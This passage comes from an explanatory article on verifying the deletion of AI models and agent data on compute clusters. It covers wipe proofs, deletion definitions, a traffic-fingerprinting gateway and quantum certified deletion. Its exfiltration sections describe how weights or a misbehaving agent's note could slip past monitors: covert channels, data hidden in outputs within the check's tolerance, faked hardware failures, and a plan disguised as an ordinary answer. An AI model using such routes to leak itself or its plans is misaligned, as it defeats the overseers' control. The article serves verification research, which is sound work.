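For **ending a misbehaving agent's run**, the ordinary procedure is usually better too, because the remainder that the protocol leaves unwiped could hold several copies of the agent's files. The protocol might help if the agent had gained administrator control and could have tampered with the operating system. Even then, the operator can instead start the tray from a trusted drive and cut the power, which also clears the remainder.

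The wipe is better suited to destroying a model. A remainder of 1 GiB can't hold a secret model of hundreds of gigabytes. After a successful proof on an isolated tray without drives, a regulator could be fairly confident that the full model is no longer in that tray's RAM or HBM. The regulator couldn't conclude anything about copies elsewhere or about a small adapter.

Amodo designed the wipe for the fourth goal, showing a rival that no undeclared model or data survives on a cluster. With today's methods, it could at best rule out surviving large models, one isolated rack at a time, and only if the pieces left in many racks can't be put back together. It can't rule out that an individual agent's memory survives. Nobody has yet run the most relevant test, which is to wipe a full rack while someone tries to cheat.

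An inspector standing next to the rack could clear RAM and HBM more simply by removing the drives and unplugging everything, but a proof can run often without anyone in the room. Cankaya wants to avoid manual inspection wherever possible, to protect the owner's secrets and because a treaty might cover far more machines than inspectors could visit. He treats memory challenges as an optional addition to other monitoring. He thinks a verifier doesn't need to make cheating impossible if a cheating owner would have to avoid detection every time. Frequent wipes at unpredictable times would fit that approach, because an owner would have to hide or move an undeclared model before each wipe.

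## What a wipe cannot show about copies elsewhere

An owner who wants to keep a model can copy it to another machine and then let the verifier wipe the first one. The proof of erasure will succeed because the data is gone from the machine under test. Copying a file doesn't change it, so the original carries no sign of the copying. The proof covers only the memory that the verifier filled, and only at the time of the test.

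### Why one hidden disk is enough

A better set of questions would not help the verifier. Take any protocol in which a machine proves deletion by exchanging ordinary digital messages:

1. An honest owner runs a program that deletes the file and answers the verifier's questions. A usable protocol has to accept these answers.
2. A dishonest owner first copies the file to a spare disk, unplugs the disk and puts it in a drawer.
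3. The dishonest owner then runs the honest program, unchanged, on the same machine.
4. The verifier receives the same answers at the same speed and has to accept them too.

Proofs of secure erasure can rule out copies elsewhere only by assuming a limit on the prover's memory, as *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) points out. A prover who keeps a copy on a separate disk breaks that assumption.

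Encrypting the file and destroying the key doesn't help either, because the owner would then have to prove that no copy of the key exists. A 32-byte key is also easier to hide than a terabyte file.

### What deletion can mean instead

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, accept that a company generally can't prove to a user that it has deleted their data, since it could always keep a secret copy. They propose that an honest company judge its own deletion procedure by whether the company ends up as if it had never received the data.

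The definition compares two versions of events. In the real one, a user sends data to the company and later has it deleted. In the ideal one, the user never sends anything. A test *D* then examines the company's remaining memory and everything that outsiders have seen, and outputs 1 or 0. The company complies if, for every possible test,

**| P(*D* = 1 in the real version) − P(*D* = 1 in the ideal version) | ≤ ε**

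where ε is negligibly small.

This standard is stricter than removing the text. If the maintenance agent numbers its customer requests and the operator deletes request 412 completely, the list jumps from 411 to 413. A test that looks for a gap can then distinguish the real version from the ideal one, so the operator fails. Garg and colleagues suggest data structures whose layout doesn't depend on what they used to hold.

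Sharing the data also breaks the rule, because the test includes what outsiders saw. A weaker version, *conditional* compliance, allows a company to store data with a supplier if it passes on deletion requests and the supplier complies. The same conditions would apply to an agent's notes on a shared message board. If the data turns up later, the supplier is at fault, but neither version of the rule can detect a company that lies.

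For a server that may be dishonest, Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019), in *Proving Erasure*, define *privacy delegation*. The server holds a message for a user and later presents a certificate that nobody has read it. They compare this to an alarm bell, since it reveals a leak but doesn't prevent one. An eavesdropper then has to say whether the server held the real message or a dummy, and would be right half the time by guessing. The protocol is secure if

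**P(user accepts) × (P(eavesdropper is right, given that the user accepts) − ½)**

is negligible. With ordinary bits, the server can copy the message and otherwise behave honestly. The user always accepts and the eavesdropper is always right, which gives 1 × (1 − ½) = ½, the worst possible score. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf therefore turned to quantum states, which nobody can copy in general.

### Recording what leaves the cluster

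For ordinary data, a verifier can instead collect evidence about whether a copy ever left. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they outline combines special-purpose hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

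Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a design for part of that hardware. It works as follows:

1. Every cable between the cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet that a sender could use for hidden signals, such as port numbers and padding. Where it needs random values, the owner and the verifier each commit to a number, reveal it and combine the two, so neither controls the result.
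3. The gateway releases packets on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information that their timing could carry.
4. It hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A passive optical splitter gives the owner a copy of this signal, so the owner can check that nothing else is leaving.
5. The owner stores the full contents.
6. The verifier later picks a hash. The owner sends the matching prompts and outputs to a checking facility, which runs the declared model again and compares the results with the hash.

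Because the verifier already has the hashes, the owner can't alter the record. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, so the design avoids the weakness of signed attestations. The verifier can't recover the text from the hashes, provided each hash covers enough of it. A packet with a single token has only about 200,000 possible contents, so a verifier could hash them all to find the match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

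In the worst case, the owner would have to store an estimated 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. The hard disks would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The archive complicates erasure because it keeps everything an agent sent out of the cluster. If the agent program runs outside the cluster, the archive also contains the agent's prompts. The owner should encrypt the archive under its own key and destroy that key when the duty to keep the records ends.

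The traffic record and a wipe could together support a claim that neither supports alone. Suppose an owner trains a secret model inside the cluster after the gateway is in place. If the record rules out a transfer large enough to carry the weights, and a later wipe covers the whole cluster, there are few places where a complete copy could remain. The record also covers incoming data, so the verifier can look for a model loaded back after the wipe. However, the design doesn't limit hidden messages in incoming traffic.

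The argument fails for a model that came from outside or existed before the gateway, since a copy could already be elsewhere. It also fails if someone carries a drive out or uses a hidden radio link. Preventing this requires physical monitoring, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

The researchers have not yet built the gateway. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/2,600 of what one 100-gigabit link can carry. Other engineers have built devices that scrub traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and stock exchanges already use similar network taps. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team.

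### Why a note escapes more easily than a model

Some information could still get past the gateway. The table shows how long different amounts of data would take to leave at four transfer rates. Each time is the number of bits divided by the rate, so 1 TB (8 trillion bits) takes 8,000 seconds at 1 gigabit per second.

| Channel | 1 TB of weights | The maintenance agent's files (150 MB) | A 10 KB note |
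|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary link, 1 Gb/s | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1.2 seconds | 0.08 milliseconds |
| Hidden in model outputs, 40 Mb/s | 2.3 days | 30 seconds | 2 milliseconds |
| Covert channel, 1 kb/s | about 250 years | 14 days | 80 seconds |
| Faked hardware failures, 1 kb per day | 22 million years | 3,300 years | 80 days |

The rates for hidden outputs and faked failures are worst-case estimates by Cankaya and colleagues for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity. A model's answers may differ slightly when the checking facility runs it again, so the facility has to tolerate small differences. A dishonest owner can use that tolerance to leak information through the outputs. The researchers expect the leak to shrink if operators make their models' calculations exactly repeatable.

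In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) give the more reassuring estimate that checking outputs would lengthen the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200 days. Cankaya and colleagues use the same result, that about half a percent of output can carry hidden data, but apply it to a cluster with roughly 70 times as much output. To estimate how long a theft would take, one therefore has to convert the permitted share of output into bits per day.

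In the 1 kb/s row, a limit that would keep the weights in for 250 years would delay the note by 80 seconds. To delay the note for a year, the verifier would have to limit all hidden channels combined to one bit every six and a half minutes. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) reach a similar conclusion about their output monitor in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Some leaks are too slow for it to detect, and although stealing the weights in bulk at those rates would take a long time, small secrets could still escape.

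Random challenges have the same bias. Suppose the owner of the 100,000-GPU cluster sends 1 TB of weights openly, mixed in with a year's traffic, and each hash covers a 20 KB group of output. About one group in 1.3 million then contains weights, so 3.8 million random challenges would have a 95% chance of finding one. Checking the challenged groups would take relatively little work because they contain only about two seconds of the cluster's output, though the facility would also have to process the prompts. If the note were in a single group, the same number of challenges would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of finding it.

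Even a challenge that covers the note may not expose it. If the agent wrote its plan as part of an ordinary answer, the declared model will produce the same answer again and the hash will match, so someone would have to read the text and recognise the plan. After an incident, investigators who know what the note said can search the archive for it.

The limit on weights can also be defeated if an encrypted copy of the model is already outside, perhaps in an old backup, because the owner then only needs to send its 256-bit key. Sending the key takes about a quarter of a second at 1 kb/s, or about six hours through faked failures.

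### Deletion certificates from quantum physics

The hidden-disk argument depends on being able to copy data. An unknown quantum state can't, in general, be copied, and *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) uses this to design encrypted messages whose recipient can prove they deleted them. The paper compares this to returning a locked safe. Someone who didn't have the key while holding the safe can't read what was inside, even if they get the key later.

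The scheme uses *qubits*, quantum systems such as single photons that can each carry one bit. A sender can write the bit in either of two *bases*, here called straight and diagonal. Measuring a qubit in the sender's basis gives the right bit, but measuring it in the other basis gives a random bit and destroys the original.

Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*, describe a simple version that encrypts one bit. With six qubits, it could look like this:

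| Qubit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis (secret) | straight | diagonal | diagonal | straight | diagonal | straight |
| Bit written | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Result of measuring in the diagonal basis | 0 (random) | 0 | 1 | 1 (random) | 1 | 1 (random) |

The straight qubits hold 1, 0 and 0. Their sum is odd, so the mask is 1. To send the message 1, the sender flips it with the mask and sends the resulting 0 along with the qubits. A recipient who later learns the bases can measure qubits 1, 4 and 6 correctly, work out the mask and recover the message.

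To delete the message, the recipient measures all six qubits in the diagonal basis and returns the results, 0 0 1 1 1 1, as a certificate. The sender checks only qubits 2, 3 and 5. The measurement has destroyed the bits in the straight qubits, so learning the bases afterwards no longer lets the recipient read the message.

A cheating recipient could measure everything in the straight basis to keep the mask, but would then have to guess the three check bits, with a 1 in 8 chance of getting them all right. With 128 check bits, the chance would be about 3 in 10^39. The security proofs also cover more complicated attacks.

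The mask protects against a recipient who reads only a few qubits. The earlier protocol by Coiteux-Roy and Wolf stored the message bits directly in the straight qubits. With 1,000 message bits and 100 check bits, a server could read the first message bit and still pass the check about 95% of the time. In the scheme above, reading one straight qubit reveals nothing about the message, because the mask depends on all the straight qubits.

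Later work extended the method to other kinds of encryption. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) begins with a secret split between two people and builds up to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for the recipient. In the strongest current schemes, even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot recover the message after a valid deletion certificate has been issued.

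Those schemes used to need roughly 128 qubits per bit at a common security level. Chung and colleagues reduced this, at least in theory, to slightly more than one for long messages. A terabyte of weights would still take more than 8 trillion qubits.

Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi (2023) reported the first experiment in *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion*. They sent single photons with two, four or eight possible states. The error rates were 0.96%, 2.4% and 7.2%, well below the limits of 11%, 18.9% and 24.7% at which the protocol stops working. About 1,000 photons per second passed through the equipment. At the best rate, 1.85 bits per message photon, sending 1 TB would take more than 130 years even if every photon carried part of the message.

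The experiment had no quantum memory to hold the photons, so the recipient had to choose between reading and deleting them as they arrived. A storage service would need to keep the qubits intact until the customer asked for deletion.

Better equipment would not make this method work for the weights on the example tray. They are ordinary bits that the owner could have copied at any time, and encoding them in qubits now would not erase any copies already made. The recipient also must not learn the key before it hands over the certificate, because with the key it could read the message without disturbing the qubits and then produce a valid certificate. A server that runs a model has to read the weights, so it can't meet this condition. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* proposes having the server compute on data that stays encrypted, but the server would have to be a quantum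 computer.
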